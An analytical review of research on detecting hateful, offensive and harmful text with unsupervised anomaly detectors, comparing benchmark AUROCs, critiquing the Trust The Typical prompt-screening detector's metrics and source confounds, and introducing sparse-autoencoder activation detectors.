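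For *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built six detection problems from existing labelled collections. In each, they treated one class as normal and kept only enough of the other to make up about 3% of the texts. Two of the collections consist of tweets. One has 4,163 normal tweets and 124 that annotators labelled as hate speech. The other, OLID, has 620 inoffensive tweets and 21 offensive ones. The remaining four collections cover spam emails, spam text messages, false news about COVID-19 and false statements that professional fact-checkers rated.

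The researchers turned every text into an embedding with each of eight encoders, from MiniLM, a small model with 22.7 million parameters, to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They then ran eight standard anomaly detectors on each set of embeddings, for 64 combinations in total. One detector uses the nearest-neighbour distance. Others compare the density of embeddings around a text with the density around its neighbours, draw a boundary around most of the data, or look for extreme values in the embedding.

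Cao and colleagues fitted each detector on the whole collection, including the hateful tweets. Without a clean reference corpus, the detectors could rely only on hateful tweets being rare and different from the rest. In one respect, this test is less supervised than the usual one-class design, because nobody had to remove the hateful tweets first.

Spam was fairly easy to detect. With default settings, the best AUROC was 0.964 on emails and 0.882 on text messages, compared with 0.642 on hate speech and 0.559 on OLID. Cao and colleagues report that scores on the last two collections rarely exceeded 0.6. Because OLID had only 21 offensive tweets, its score has a margin of error of about ±0.13 and is consistent with guessing. The margin for hate speech is about ±0.05, so that score probably reflects a real but weak signal, although choosing the best of 64 attempts inflates it.

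False claims may be easier to detect when they come from different sources than the true ones. In the COVID-19 collection, the accurate items came from verified news outlets and the false ones from tweets, posts and articles, and the best AUROC was 0.954. In the fact-checkers' collection, the true and false statements had no such difference in origin, and the best AUROC was 0.792. The two collections also cover different subjects, so the source is probably only part of the reason for the gap.

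On hate speech, more than half of the combinations had an AUROC below 0.5, worse than guessing, even with the best settings Cao and colleagues found for each detector. These combinations tended to rank ordinary tweets as more unusual than hateful ones. The lowest score, 0.302, came from the stella encoder with COPOD, a detector that looks for extreme values. Reversing that ranking would give an AUROC of 0.698, higher than any of the 64 combinations achieved as designed, but a developer would need labelled tweets to discover that it needed reversing.

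The reversal may occur because hateful tweets repeat a limited set of targets and complaints, while ordinary tweets cover a much wider range of topics. A tweet about an obscure video game could then have a more extreme embedding than a tweet insulting a large ethnic group. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but they do show that a developer can't assume in advance which class will have the more extreme embeddings.

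Cao and colleagues projected the embeddings onto two-dimensional maps. Spam messages formed compact clusters, while hateful and offensive tweets were scattered among normal ones. For example, a garbled, misspelt spam email advertising painkillers was at the edge of its map, while an OLID tweet claiming that "#metoo are all racist" was among ordinary tweets. Such maps distort distances, so the AUROCs are stronger evidence, but both suggest that hateful and ordinary text overlap heavily.

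Anomalies can be hard to find even when they form a compact cluster. On the spam text messages, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.229 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It was fitted on data that included all 144 spam messages, and because these resembled one another, each had close neighbours and looked normal. Detectors that look for extreme values did much better on the same collection. Scattered hateful tweets don't form such a cluster, but they are also hard to detect because their closest neighbours are often ordinary tweets.

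Cao and colleagues attribute the poor results on hate speech to missing context. Hate speech may depend on sarcasm, cultural references or the speaker's intention, which an embedding of a single tweet may not capture. This explanation is plausible for the #metoo tweet, which a person might also struggle to classify without knowing the conversation. It is less convincing for blunt insults, whose meaning is clear from the words alone.

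### Whether a clean reference corpus helps

The hateful tweets in the data may have made the detectors less accurate, just as the spam messages did with the nearest-neighbour detector. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting detectors on normal text only. It uses ten collections, including the two tweet collections from TAD-Bench. For each collection, the reference corpus is 70% of the normal texts, and the test set is the other 30% plus all the anomalies.

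The paper also introduces a new detector, MCA², which combines embeddings of the same text from several encoders. For each encoder, it trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an embedding and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal text should make larger errors on unusual text. MCA² also learns how the compressed embeddings from different encoders correspond on normal text, and raises a text's anomaly score when they don't match as expected. Another network sets the weight of each encoder for each text.

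The best scores did improve, but hate remained the hardest target.

| Collection | Best AUROC from Cao and colleagues, default settings | Best AUROC in *Beyond a Single Perspective* |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 0.964 | 0.990 |
| Spam text messages | 0.882 | 0.967 |
| False COVID-19 news | 0.954 | 0.978 |
| False statements | 0.792 | 0.797 |
| Hate speech | 0.642 | 0.738 |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 0.559 | 0.636 |

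Fitting on clean data explains some of the improvement on hate speech. LOF, a detector that compares local density, scored below 0.5 on embeddings from OpenAI's largest embedding model when Cao and colleagues fitted it on the mixed data, but 0.592 on the same model's embeddings when it was fitted on normal tweets only. ECOD, which looks for extreme values, stayed below 0.4 in both studies, so it ranks hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones even when the fitting data contains no hateful tweets.

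The gain also depended on the encoders. MCA² reached 0.738 on hate speech with three OpenAI encoders but only 0.565 with a mixture of OpenAI, BERT, Qwen and Llama models. On OLID the mixture scored 0.489, no better than guessing. Without the comparison between encoders, MCA² fell from 0.636 to 0.518 on OLID, so the reconstruction errors alone contained almost no usable signal about offensive language.

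A detector with an AUROC of 0.738 would still perform poorly in use. If the scores of hateful and ordinary tweets follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 23% of hateful tweets while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. If 2.9% of tweets are hateful, as in the collection of Cao and colleagues, only about 12% of flags would be correct.

### Benchmarks that leave hate out

Other recent benchmarks of text anomaly detection mention abuse detection as an application but don't test it. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) give the example of an abusive review that they expect a detector to flag among ordinary film reviews, but none of their datasets contains text labelled as abusive or hateful. Their nearest equivalent treats positive IMDB film reviews as normal and negative ones as anomalies, so both classes share a source, format and subject.

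Detectors performed very poorly at separating positive from negative film reviews. Xiao and Fan averaged the AUROC over ten detectors for each of 33 ways of producing embeddings, and the averages on IMDB ranged from 0.437 to 0.565. On encyclopaedia entries, where the anomalies came from a different subject category, the best average was 0.982. One of the ten detectors may have done well despite a low average, but the contrast suggests that the embeddings separate subjects much more clearly than opinions. A hateful and a friendly remark about the same religion also share a subject and differ in opinion.

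Some encoders evidently separate some classes of text from the same source well. In *NLP-ADBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) reached an AUROC of 0.945 on Yelp reviews, although both classes came from that site. They used OpenAI embeddings and LUNAR, a neural network that learns from distances between neighbouring texts. The same combination scored 0.647 on film reviews, where the best of their 19 methods reached 0.737. For the two collections of tweets, *Beyond a Single Perspective* reports that LUNAR with OpenAI's largest embedding model scored 0.719 on hate speech and 0.573 on OLID.

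Despite the poor results, some of the researchers behind TAD-Bench still list hate speech as an example of anomalous text in a later paper, *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Their new detector takes a random sample of normal texts and draws a sphere around each one, reaching as far as its nearest neighbour in the sample. It repeats this with many samples and counts how often a new text falls outside every sphere in a sample. Where a text falls within the spheres does not affect its score. This saves memory and suits anomalies at the edge of the data, but a hateful tweet surrounded by ordinary ones will usually fall inside a sphere.

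### Older methods

Researchers designed anomaly detectors specifically for text before developers could run standard detectors on ready-made embeddings. Matrix factorisation is among the oldest approaches. In *Outlier Detection for Text Data* (2017), Kannan, Woo and colleagues adapted it to find outliers. Their method puts word counts in a table, with documents along one side and words along the other, and approximates the table with a small number of topics. Documents that the topics reproduce badly count as outliers. The method would flag a recipe in a collection of legal documents, but it might miss a hateful tweet composed of common words.

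CVDD, from 2019, replaces word counts with embeddings of individual words. It learns several "context vectors", each representing a theme in the normal text, and scores a new text by its average distance from them. Researchers have since applied CVDD to activations as well. DATE, from 2021, replaces some words in normal texts and trains a network to identify the replacements and which of several replacement patterns was used. A new text gets a high anomaly score if the network's predictions for it have low confidence.

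Neither CVDD nor DATE detects hateful text well. With normal text as the reference corpus, *Beyond a Single Perspective* reports AUROCs on hate speech and OLID of 0.511 and 0.550 for CVDD, and 0.601 and 0.519 for DATE. Yet DATE reached 0.967 on spam text messages, the best score of any method on that collection. Li and colleagues attribute DATE's strength on such messages to their surface features, such as strings of numbers, odd formatting and urgent phrases, all of which may be absent from hateful text.

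### What labels add to the same embeddings

The results so far could mean that embeddings lack the information needed to recognise hate, or that they contain it in a form an unsupervised detector can't pick out. Training a supervised classifier on the same embeddings can distinguish between these explanations. Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026), at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, compared supervised and unsupervised detectors in this way in *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*.

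They used datasets in three languages. The Lithuanian one, which they created, has 12,054 comments from news portals and social networks, 53.7% of them hateful. The Russian one has 163,187 user comments, 19.3% of them toxic. The English one merges many earlier collections of hateful and offensive text into 360,493 comments, 27.0% of them in the hateful class.

Only the Lithuanian dataset controls for subject by design. The researchers gathered neutral and hateful comments on each of five subjects: ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, countries, politics, and religion. Subject is still a small clue to whether a comment is hateful, since 865 of the 1,042 comments on gender and sexual orientation are hateful, compared with 837 of the 1,803 on religion. The comments also come from several outlets, so they only loosely share a source. The English dataset fits the same-source design even less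 closely, because its component collections may differ in style, in their share of hate, and in how their annotators defined hate.

Vaičiukynas and colleagues computed embeddings with six multilingual encoders, which they call potion, gemma, bge, snow, jina and e5. The embeddings range from 256 numbers, for potion, to 1,024. For each encoder they trained a supervised classifier and a one-class detector, and tested both by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine parts of the data and testing on the tenth until every comment had served as test data.

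The supervised classifier was CatBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The one-class detector was HBOS (histogram-based outlier score), which makes a separate histogram of each embedding dimension's values in the training texts. It scores a new text by combining how common each of the text's values is in those histograms. Vaičiukynas and colleagues fitted HBOS on hateful text only, so a text that scores as normal resembles known hate.

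| Language | Best one-class AUROC | Weakest supervised AUROC | Best supervised AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.689 (jina) | 0.815 (gemma) | 0.887 (jina) |
| Russian | 0.890 (e5) | 0.930 (potion) | 0.978 (e5) |
| English | 0.731 (gemma) | 0.770 (potion) | 0.859 (e5) |

In every language, the weakest supervised result was better than the best one-class result. So the embeddings of single comments contain a good deal of information about hate, even without the surrounding conversation. This weakens the missing-context explanation, although the comments differ from the tweets that Cao and colleagues used.

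The Russian one-class result is very good, perhaps partly because the annotators labelled toxicity in general, and rude comments share swear words and insults that an encoder can represent easily. Of the best one-class scores for each of the three datasets, the lowest is for the Lithuanian dataset, where the researchers tried to match subjects. This may be because differences in subject helped detection in the other two, but three datasets in different languages are too few to establish that.

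The researchers also reported accuracy at the threshold where a detector is equally accurate on hateful and neutral text. For Lithuanian, the best supervised classifier reached 81.0% and the best one-class detector reached 63.6%. If 1% of comments were hateful, about 4% of the comments flagged by the supervised classifier at these thresholds would be hateful, compared with under 2% of those flagged by the one-class detector.

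The general advantage of supervised learning is probably smaller than the study suggests, because HBOS is a weak one-class detector. It scores each embedding dimension separately, so it misses patterns that depend on a combination of dimensions. Suppose that two dimensions can each be high or low. In hateful texts, both are high or both are low, equally often. In ordinary texts, one is high and the other low, and each is equally often the high one. Each dimension is then high half the time in both classes, so HBOS gives every text the same score and its AUROC is 0.5. A decision tree that checks both dimensions can separate the classes perfectly.

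HBOS also performed worse when Vaičiukynas and colleagues compressed the embeddings to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the texts vary most. The one-class AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.831 for e5 in Russian and from 0.731 to 0.613 for gemma in English, even though these directions are uncorrelated, which should suit a detector that treats each one separately. The researchers infer that HBOS needs fine detail that the compression removes. The supervised scores hardly changed, because CatBoost could learn from the labels which of the 64 directions matter for hate.

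A fairer comparison would include a stronger one-class detector, such as a nearest-neighbour score, and fit it once on hateful text and once on neutral text. The Kaunas study did neither, so it doesn't measure how well a detector fitted on acceptable Lithuanian comments would find hateful ones.

### Modelling hateful text instead of ordinary text

The Kaunas detector reverses the usual one-class design by modelling hateful text and flagging whatever resembles it. This design should handle many benign shifts better than one that flags anything unfamiliar, because a harmless comment on a new topic, such as an obscure video game, is unlikely to resemble known hateful text.

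But this design estimates only the numerator of the ideal ratio, so it can flag harmless text that shares its subject and wording with hate. "Immigrants should be allowed to have children" differs from a hateful sentence by a single word. If a model of hateful text gives it a probability of $10^{-15}$, a threshold of $10^{-17}$, chosen to catch hate in less common wording, would flag this sentence too. Its high probability among safe texts should keep it from being flagged, but the detector doesn't estimate that probability.

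Researchers have built several versions of this design. *Deep One-Class Hate Speech Detection Model* (Bose and Su, 2022) uses a neural network to extract features from posts, draws a one-class boundary around the hateful posts, and classifies any text inside it as hate. The posts came from benchmark datasets that annotators had already labelled.

Perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of a text's word probabilities, can also measure resemblance. It is low when a model predicts the text well. In *Perplexed by Quality*, also from 2022, Jansen, Tong and colleagues trained a language model only on adult and harmful text and used its perplexity to filter web pages in several languages. They took low perplexity as a sign that a page resembled the training text. The pages came from all over the web, and pornography differs from most of them in subject as well as acceptability, so success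 at this task is weak evidence that the method could distinguish hateful comments from others on the same forum.

Serrà, Leontiadis and colleagues modelled both classes instead of one. In *Class-based Prediction Errors to Detect Hate Speech with Out-of-vocabulary Words* (2017), they trained a separate model on each class to predict the next character, then gave the models' prediction errors to a classifier. A harmless sentence about immigrants might be easy for both models to predict, and the classifier could learn from the difference between their errors. Working with characters also helps with new or deliberately misspelt insults, which a fixed list of words would miss. But the method needs labelled examples of both classes, so it is a supervised classifier built from language models.

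Modelling only hateful text still requires people to label it first, so Vaičiukynas and colleagues call their one-class setting "pseudo-unsupervised". In their view, its practical advantage is that it needs examples of hate but no labelled neutral text.

That advantage is small if annotators look for hate in an ordinary stream of posts. If 1% of posts are hateful, annotators must label about 100,000 posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. They also identify about 99,000 harmless posts, which a developer could use to train a supervised classifier without further labelling. The developer can avoid most of this work by collecting text from forums known for hate. But the hateful examples would then come from different places than the ordinary posts the detector has to screen, and the detector might learn to recognise the forums.

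## Tests in which ordinary and hateful text come from different sources

Unsupervised detectors score much higher when ordinary and hateful text come from different sources. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues fitted a detector on instructions to AI assistants and tested it mostly on abusive text from social media and news sites. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.994 on OffensEval, a benchmark that uses the OLID tweets. The best detector in *Beyond a Single Perspective* reached only 0.636 on OLID.

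The two results aren't directly comparable, because the detectors and encoders differed and the lower score is based on only 21 offensive tweets. The ordinary texts also differed, with instructions used in the first case and inoffensive tweets in the second. An offensive tweet may be much easier to tell apart from an instruction than from another tweet.

### How the detector scores a text

The method comes from *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024), which used it to find unusual photographs and pictures made by image generators. *Trust The Typical* keeps most of the procedure but replaces the image encoders with text encoders.

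Three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, each turn a text into an embedding. The detector rescales each embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters. For each encoder, it then computes the four neighbourhood statistics (precision, density, recall and coverage), which reflect how close the text lies to the reference texts. This gives 12 numbers for each text.

To teach the detector which lists are normal, Ganguly and colleagues split the reference corpus at random into two halves, one to stand in for new text and the other to serve as the reference. They then fitted a one-class model to the resulting lists, using a Gaussian mixture in one version and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data, in the other. A text gets a high anomaly score if its 12 numbers form an unusual combination.

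The paper's main text lists Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant as the sources of the reference corpus. The appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, and draws equally from all four. In hh-rlhf, people chose the better of two replies, and elsewhere the paper describes the preferred replies as containing "extensive toxic content". Unless the researchers filtered this data first, the detector may have learned from some toxic text after all.

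### Results against supervised classifiers

Ganguly and colleagues compared their detector with several supervised classifiers on six collections of toxic or hateful text. The table gives the AUROC, then the FPR@95, for the support-vector version of their detector, Perspective API, and two classifiers built to screen language models, DuoGuard and PolyGuard.

| Test set | *Trust The Typical* | Perspective API | DuoGuard | PolyGuard |
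|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994, 2.0% | 0.921, 51.7% | 0.827, 75.2% | 0.783, 53.2% |
| Davidson | 0.991, 3.5% | 0.979, 10.7% | 0.895, 61.7% | 0.879, 22.2% |
| HatEval | 0.990, 4.1% | 0.938, 40.7% | 0.789, 81.2% | 0.888, 25.9% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.968, 16.7% | 0.937, 51.1% | 0.793, 91.1% | 0.735, 53.8% |
| Civil Comments | 0.968, 17.2% | 0.971, 14.1% | 0.879, 67.4% | 0.790, 54.5% |
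| HASOC | 0.963, 18.6% | 0.948, 40.6% | 0.824, 82.3% | 0.788, 52.1% |

These are very good results for a method that needs no harmful examples, but the paper overstates the detector's lead. It claims that the detector "decisively outperforms all baselines", although Perspective does better on Civil Comments by both measures. It also compares the detector's FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline". Those figures are DuoGuard's, and Perspective and PolyGuard both have lower ones. On Davidson, the detector's FPR@95 is about a third of Perspective's, compared with about one-eighteenth of DuoGuard's.

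The FPR@95 figures also seem to be shares of the toxic texts, although Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of the safe texts. In one of their tests, which used 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, the detector's FPR@95 was 25.17%. That is 151 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives the same percentage. The test's F1 scores, which combine the share of targets found with the share of selections that are correct, also suggest that safe prompts were treated as the target. Several weak methods have an F1 of exactly 0.8333, which is the result of calling all 2,100 prompts safe when safe prompts are the target.

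So the reported FPR@95 is probably the share of harmful texts that the detector misses when it lets 95% of safe texts through. If so, the 2.0% on OffensEval means that the detector catches 98% of offensive tweets while flagging 5% of instructions. If 1% of texts were hateful, about 17% of the texts it flagged would be hateful. Under the paper's own definition, that figure would be about 32%. The AUROCs don't depend on which class is the target.

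### Hateful text or social-media posts

The main objection to these results is that the detector may be recognising online posts and comments rather than hate. The safe texts are mostly requests for help from an assistant. The texts in OffensEval, Davidson, HatEval and HASOC come from social media, and those in Civil Comments are comments on news articles. A detector could separate the two groups by format, slang, or whether the text asks for something.

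Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, in slides about *Forte*, define covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged. A shift from instructions to harmless tweets is an example.

If the detector responds mainly to the source of a text, it should do worse when harmful texts are phrased like ordinary requests. On BeaverTails and XSTest, whose harmful texts are phrased this way, the support-vector version's AUROC fell to 0.608 and 0.580. The Gaussian-mixture version scored 0.728 and 0.679, still below DuoGuard's 0.853 and 0.842. On four attack benchmarks, the support-vector version scored 0.958 (AdvBench), 0.862 (JailbreakBench), 0.810 (HarmBench) and 0.759 (MaliciousInstruct).

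The objection predicts this result, but the kind of harm changed along with the format. BeaverTails and XSTest contain much besides hate, and a calmly worded dangerous question may be harder to detect than an insult, whatever its source. DuoGuard also did worse on XSTest than on Davidson, but its AUROC fell by only about 0.05, compared with 0.41 for the unsupervised detector. This difference makes the source explanation more likely.

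The detector did very well on some harmful texts that aren't social-media posts. On a dataset also called PolyGuard, its AUROC was 0.995 for harmful prompts about code and 0.998 for prompts that violate human-resources policies. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves "a consistent geometric signature" across subjects. But they didn't report how the detector scored harmless prompts from the same subjects. A harmless question about parental leave might also lie far from the reference corpus, in which case the detector would be recognising the subject of the prompts rather than their harmfulness.

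### The results in 14 languages

The multilingual tests have the same problem. Ganguly and colleagues fitted a detector on 30,000 OpenAssistant prompts, which they describe as English, and tested it on toxic prompts in 14 languages from the RTP-LX benchmark. Its AUROC varied little, from 0.977 in Russian to 0.982 in Portuguese. DuoGuard's AUROC varied more, from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French, but was higher than the unsupervised detector's in English, German, Spanish, French and Chinese. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the Gaussian-mixture version of the detector scored between 0.947 and 0.960 in nine languages.

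The appendix describes up to 800 harmful prompts per language but no harmless ones. The harmless text in each comparison came from the held-out safe corpus, so a detector that flagged every Japanese sentence would have scored well on Japanese. The test therefore can't support the claim that a single detector could work across many languages without separate calibration. A Japanese operator would need to know how often the detector flags ordinary Japanese text, such as a question about train times, but the test didn't measure this.

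The English score of 0.980 is some evidence against a simple version of this worry, because it is about as high as the others even without a foreign language. But the toxic English prompts also came from a different source than the safe ones, and all the scores are so close to 1 that an extra effect of language would be hard to see.

### The best evidence that the detector responds to harm

The strongest reply to the objection comes from a test on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, the tendency of safety systems to reject harmless prompts that look harmful. Ganguly and colleagues fitted the detector on 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts and tested it on another 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones from the same benchmark. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931 and higher than the 0.891 of Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta.

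This result suggests that the method can detect something related to harm, at least when its reference corpus closely matches the harmless text in the test. A difference between platforms can't explain the result, because both kinds of prompt came from the same benchmark and the safe ones were chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The toxic prompts may still differ from the safe ones in style or subject, since they form a separate part of the benchmark.

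But the detector was fitted on OR-Bench's own safe prompts, which removed the main difficulty. Over-refusal is a concern for developers when a detector fitted on general instructions receives an odd but harmless request, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The OR-Bench result doesn't show how often the standard detector, fitted on Alpaca and similar collections, would reject such requests. The paper also claims a 75% reduction in over-refusals compared with traditional methods. That claim appears to rest on the FPR@95 figures for OR-Bench, which seem to count missed toxic prompts rather than rejected safe ones. On that reading, a threshold that accepts 95% of the safe prompts would miss 25% of the toxic ones with the support-vector version and 15% with Llama Guard 3.

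Giving the detector more information about harm made it worse. The researchers had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, write a safety analysis of each prompt and placed it before the prompt. This lowered the AUROC on OR-Bench from 0.934 to 0.858. They suggest that the explicit labels moved harmless but borderline prompts closer to the harmful ones, which would mean the encoders responded to words about danger even when the prompt was safe.

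The results on WildGuardMix, another collection of prompts, are weaker evidence. On the human-labelled part, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.791 for the best baseline. WildGuardMix has its own safe prompts, which would have allowed a test within one source, but Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of the test from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. They also treated every prompt marked as adversarial as harmful, whatever its harm label. If any of those prompts were harmless, the detector got credit for flagging them. They say that the detector outperformed WildGuard, a classifier released with the collection, but their results for this test don't include WildGuard.

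On hh-rlhf, Ganguly and colleagues did take safe and harmful text from a single source. They treated the replies that people had preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and every method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the preferred replies, which contain profanity and often differ from the rejected ones by only a few words. That seems a fair explanation, but a rejected reply may also just be less helpful, so failing to tell the two apart is little evidence of how well the methods detect hate. They acknowledge that their approach fails when safe and harmful text overlap, and conclude that it depends on a well-chosen reference corpus.

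The paper cites an AUROC of 0.978 on HILL as evidence that the detector can succeed even when harmful prompts imitate ordinary questions. But this test had only 46 harmful prompts, all from one source, and the safe prompts came from Dolly, so the detector may have recognised a style that the harmful prompts shared.

### How the other texts in a batch change a score

Recall and coverage depend on the other texts in the batch, because those texts determine the size of the neighbourhood around the new text. The same tweet can therefore look anomalous in one batch and normal in another.

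Suppose each neighbourhood extends to the nearest other text in the batch, and a hateful tweet is at a distance of 0.9 from the closest reference text. If that nearest text is a similar hateful tweet at a distance of 0.6, the neighbourhood contains no reference texts. Recall and coverage are then both 0, which makes the tweet look unusual. If the rest of the batch is instead harmless instructions, the closest at a distance of 1.0, the neighbourhood includes the reference text at 0.9. Coverage is then 1, as it would be for many ordinary instructions.

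In the toxicity tests, the detector received many similar hateful texts, with up to 10,000 from each collection. Ganguly and colleagues describe on a conference poster computing the test statistics on a mixture of texts. On a service where 1% of messages are hateful, each hateful message would usually have far fewer similar ones around it.

An experiment in the appendix shows how much the batch matters. Using all four statistics, the detector had AUROCs of at least 0.997 on four benchmarks and an FPR@95 below 2%. With only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch, the AUROCs were between 0.949 and 0.967 and the FPR@95 was between 21% and 35%. So most of the ability to rank texts survives without information from the batch, but the very low FPR@95 does not. (The full detector's scores here are higher than in the main results, so the set-up must have differed in some way.)

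Batch size may also affect the detector's accuracy. Ganguly and colleagues built the detector into vLLM, a program for running language models, to check replies as a model wrote them. This slowed generation by 1.5% with 500 prompts and 6% with 5,000. The detector had learned from a reference corpus of 1,000 instructions and checked 32 texts at a time. Under the paper's formula for average recall, harmless texts in a batch of 32 would have about 16 times the recall of texts in one half of the reference corpus. A detector fitted on the lower values might treat the higher ones as abnormal, or might need an adjustment for batch size. The researchers measured only speed in this test, so the effect of batch size on accuracy is unknown.

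### Why simpler scores fail in one test and succeed in another

Ganguly and colleagues report that older out-of-distribution methods "fail catastrophically" on toxic text. Many of those methods were designed for image classifiers and need a classifier's outputs, so the researchers trained a substitute classifier to tell the reference texts from synthetic background data. That adaptation may explain some of the poor results, but two simpler scores that don't need a classifier also did much worse than the new detector. Across the six toxicity collections, AUROCs ranged from 0.772 to 0.837 for nearest-neighbour distance and from 0.623 to 0.726 for Mahalanobis distance.

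Yet Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944 in the paper's demonstration with 10,000 safe texts. The reference corpus may explain part of the difference. The poster describes what appears to be the same demonstration and lists Alpaca as the only source of safe text. Alpaca's instructions are fairly uniform, so text from elsewhere would stand out more against them than against a mixture of collections. This would fit the objection that the detector responds to the source of a text.

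Overfitting could explain even more of the 0.944 score. Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance of the safe embeddings, which has more than half a million separate values for 1,024 dimensions. An estimate from 10,000 texts fits those texts too closely, so they seem nearer to the centre than new texts of the same kind. If the embeddings followed a bell-shaped distribution, a new harmless text would be further out than one of the original 10,000 in about 96% of pairs. The description of the demonstration doesn't mention separate safe texts for testing. If the researchers estimated the covariance from the same safe texts they scored, a score of 0.944 could arise without any difference between safe and toxic text. Real embeddings are only roughly bell-shaped, so the actual effect may be smaller.

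Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.224 on MaliciousInstruct, so it usually ranked the harmful prompts as more typical than the safe ones. The full detector scored 0.759 on the same prompts. It can do better because its one-class model flags any unusual combination of statistics, including one that arises when a text lies in a tight cluster of similar texts. That would help on a benchmark of similar prompts, but less in ordinary use, when a harmful prompt may arrive without others like it.

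The full detector's performance also depends on its encoders. When the researchers used an encoder with 4 billion parameters, the AUROC on OffensEval fell from 0.994 to 0.891, and an encoder with 8 billion raised it only to 0.901. Both larger encoders gave a lower AUROC than the original on all six toxicity collections, and with the 8-billion one, the detector scored below Perspective on every collection except HatEval. Ganguly and colleagues emphasise that their detector still beat the older unsupervised methods. But the drop weakens the poster's claim that the method is "future-proof" because developers can swap in better encoders.

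### A control with harmless posts

Ganguly and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. No independent team appears to have replicated it or published a detailed criticism.

A fairly simple experiment could show whether the detector recognises hateful text or just posts of any kind. OffensEval and Civil Comments contain harmless posts from the same platforms as the abusive ones. A researcher could keep the detector fitted on instructions, score both kinds of post in the same batches, and calculate the AUROC, which is how often an abusive post scores higher than a harmless one. If the AUROC stayed near 0.99, the source of the text would not explain the original result. If it fell to about 0.6, as in most tests on tweets alone, most of the original score would have come from telling posts apart from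 instructions. The batches should contain few abusive posts, as they would on a real platform, so that similar posts don't make one another look anomalous.

The results should also include the percentage of harmless posts that the detector flags at the threshold that lets 95% of instructions through. If it catches 98% of hateful posts at that threshold but also flags 90% of harmless ones, then out of 10,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, it would flag 9,008, and only 98 of those would be hateful. The same detector could still have an AUROC of 0.99 when the only harmless texts in the test are instructions.

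## Tests on the internal activations of language models

"Immigrants should not be allowed to have children" and "Children should not be allowed to have matches" share most of their words, so a detector that relies on word statistics has trouble telling them apart. A chatbot would probably respond to them differently. It might agree with the sentence about matches and object to the one about immigrants, or refuse to discuss it. For the replies to differ this much, the model's activations must differ at some point, so a detector that reads activations might pick up a distinction that is hard to find in the text.

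An unsupervised detector works only if hateful text produces activations that are unusual, not just different, compared with those for acceptable text. Chen and colleagues tested whether it does, using features they extracted with sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret because language models seem to represent many more concepts than the vector has entries, so each entry contributes to many concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and each activation is roughly a sum of the directions of the few concepts that apply to the text.

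A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to recover those directions. Its first half turns an activation $a$ into a longer list of features $z$, and its second half rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z=\max(0,\,W_E a+b_E),\qquad \hat a=W_D z+b_D .$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$ to keep the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

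The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most features to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose that an activation has only two entries, and that there are three features, with the directions (1, 0) for plants, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for complaints. The activation (0.6, 0.8) could be 0.6 of "plants" plus 0.8 of "questions", or simply 1.0 of "complaints". Both reconstruct it exactly. But the feature values add up to 1.4 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so training favours the description that uses one feature. (Real features have no names. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.)

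Chen and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 16,384 features for each language model. On LLaMA3-8B, an average text activated about 66 of them. They trained only on safe text, so an autoencoder may not have learned any feature for contempt or slurs. It would then represent a hateful text with features learned from maths problems, exam questions and ordinary instructions.

### How the detectors score a text

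The detectors rely on what Chen and colleagues call local sparsity, the tendency of similar texts to activate mostly the same features. Algebra problems might share one small set of features, and cooking questions might share another. A detector can then compare a new text with similar safe texts on a few dozen or a few hundred features and ignore thousands of others.

Their main detector, FreqMask-KM, is the one their theorem covers. It groups the safe texts with k-means, which assigns each text to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats. Depending on the language model, the detector uses 50 to 200 clusters and keeps the 25 to 400 features that safe texts activate most often.

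The detector uses all the features to find the cluster centre nearest to a new text, but it measures the distance to that centre using only the features it kept. Suppose it kept two features, whose average values in the nearest cluster are 2 and 3. A text with values of 5 and 1 on those features differs from the averages by 3 and 2, so its score is 3 + 2 = 5, whatever its values on the other 16,382 features.

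A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, selects features separately for each cluster by learning which ones are enough to rebuild that cluster's activations. For four of the six language models, it also adjusts the autoencoder slightly for each cluster. A text's anomaly score is the adjusted autoencoder's error in rebuilding the text's activation.

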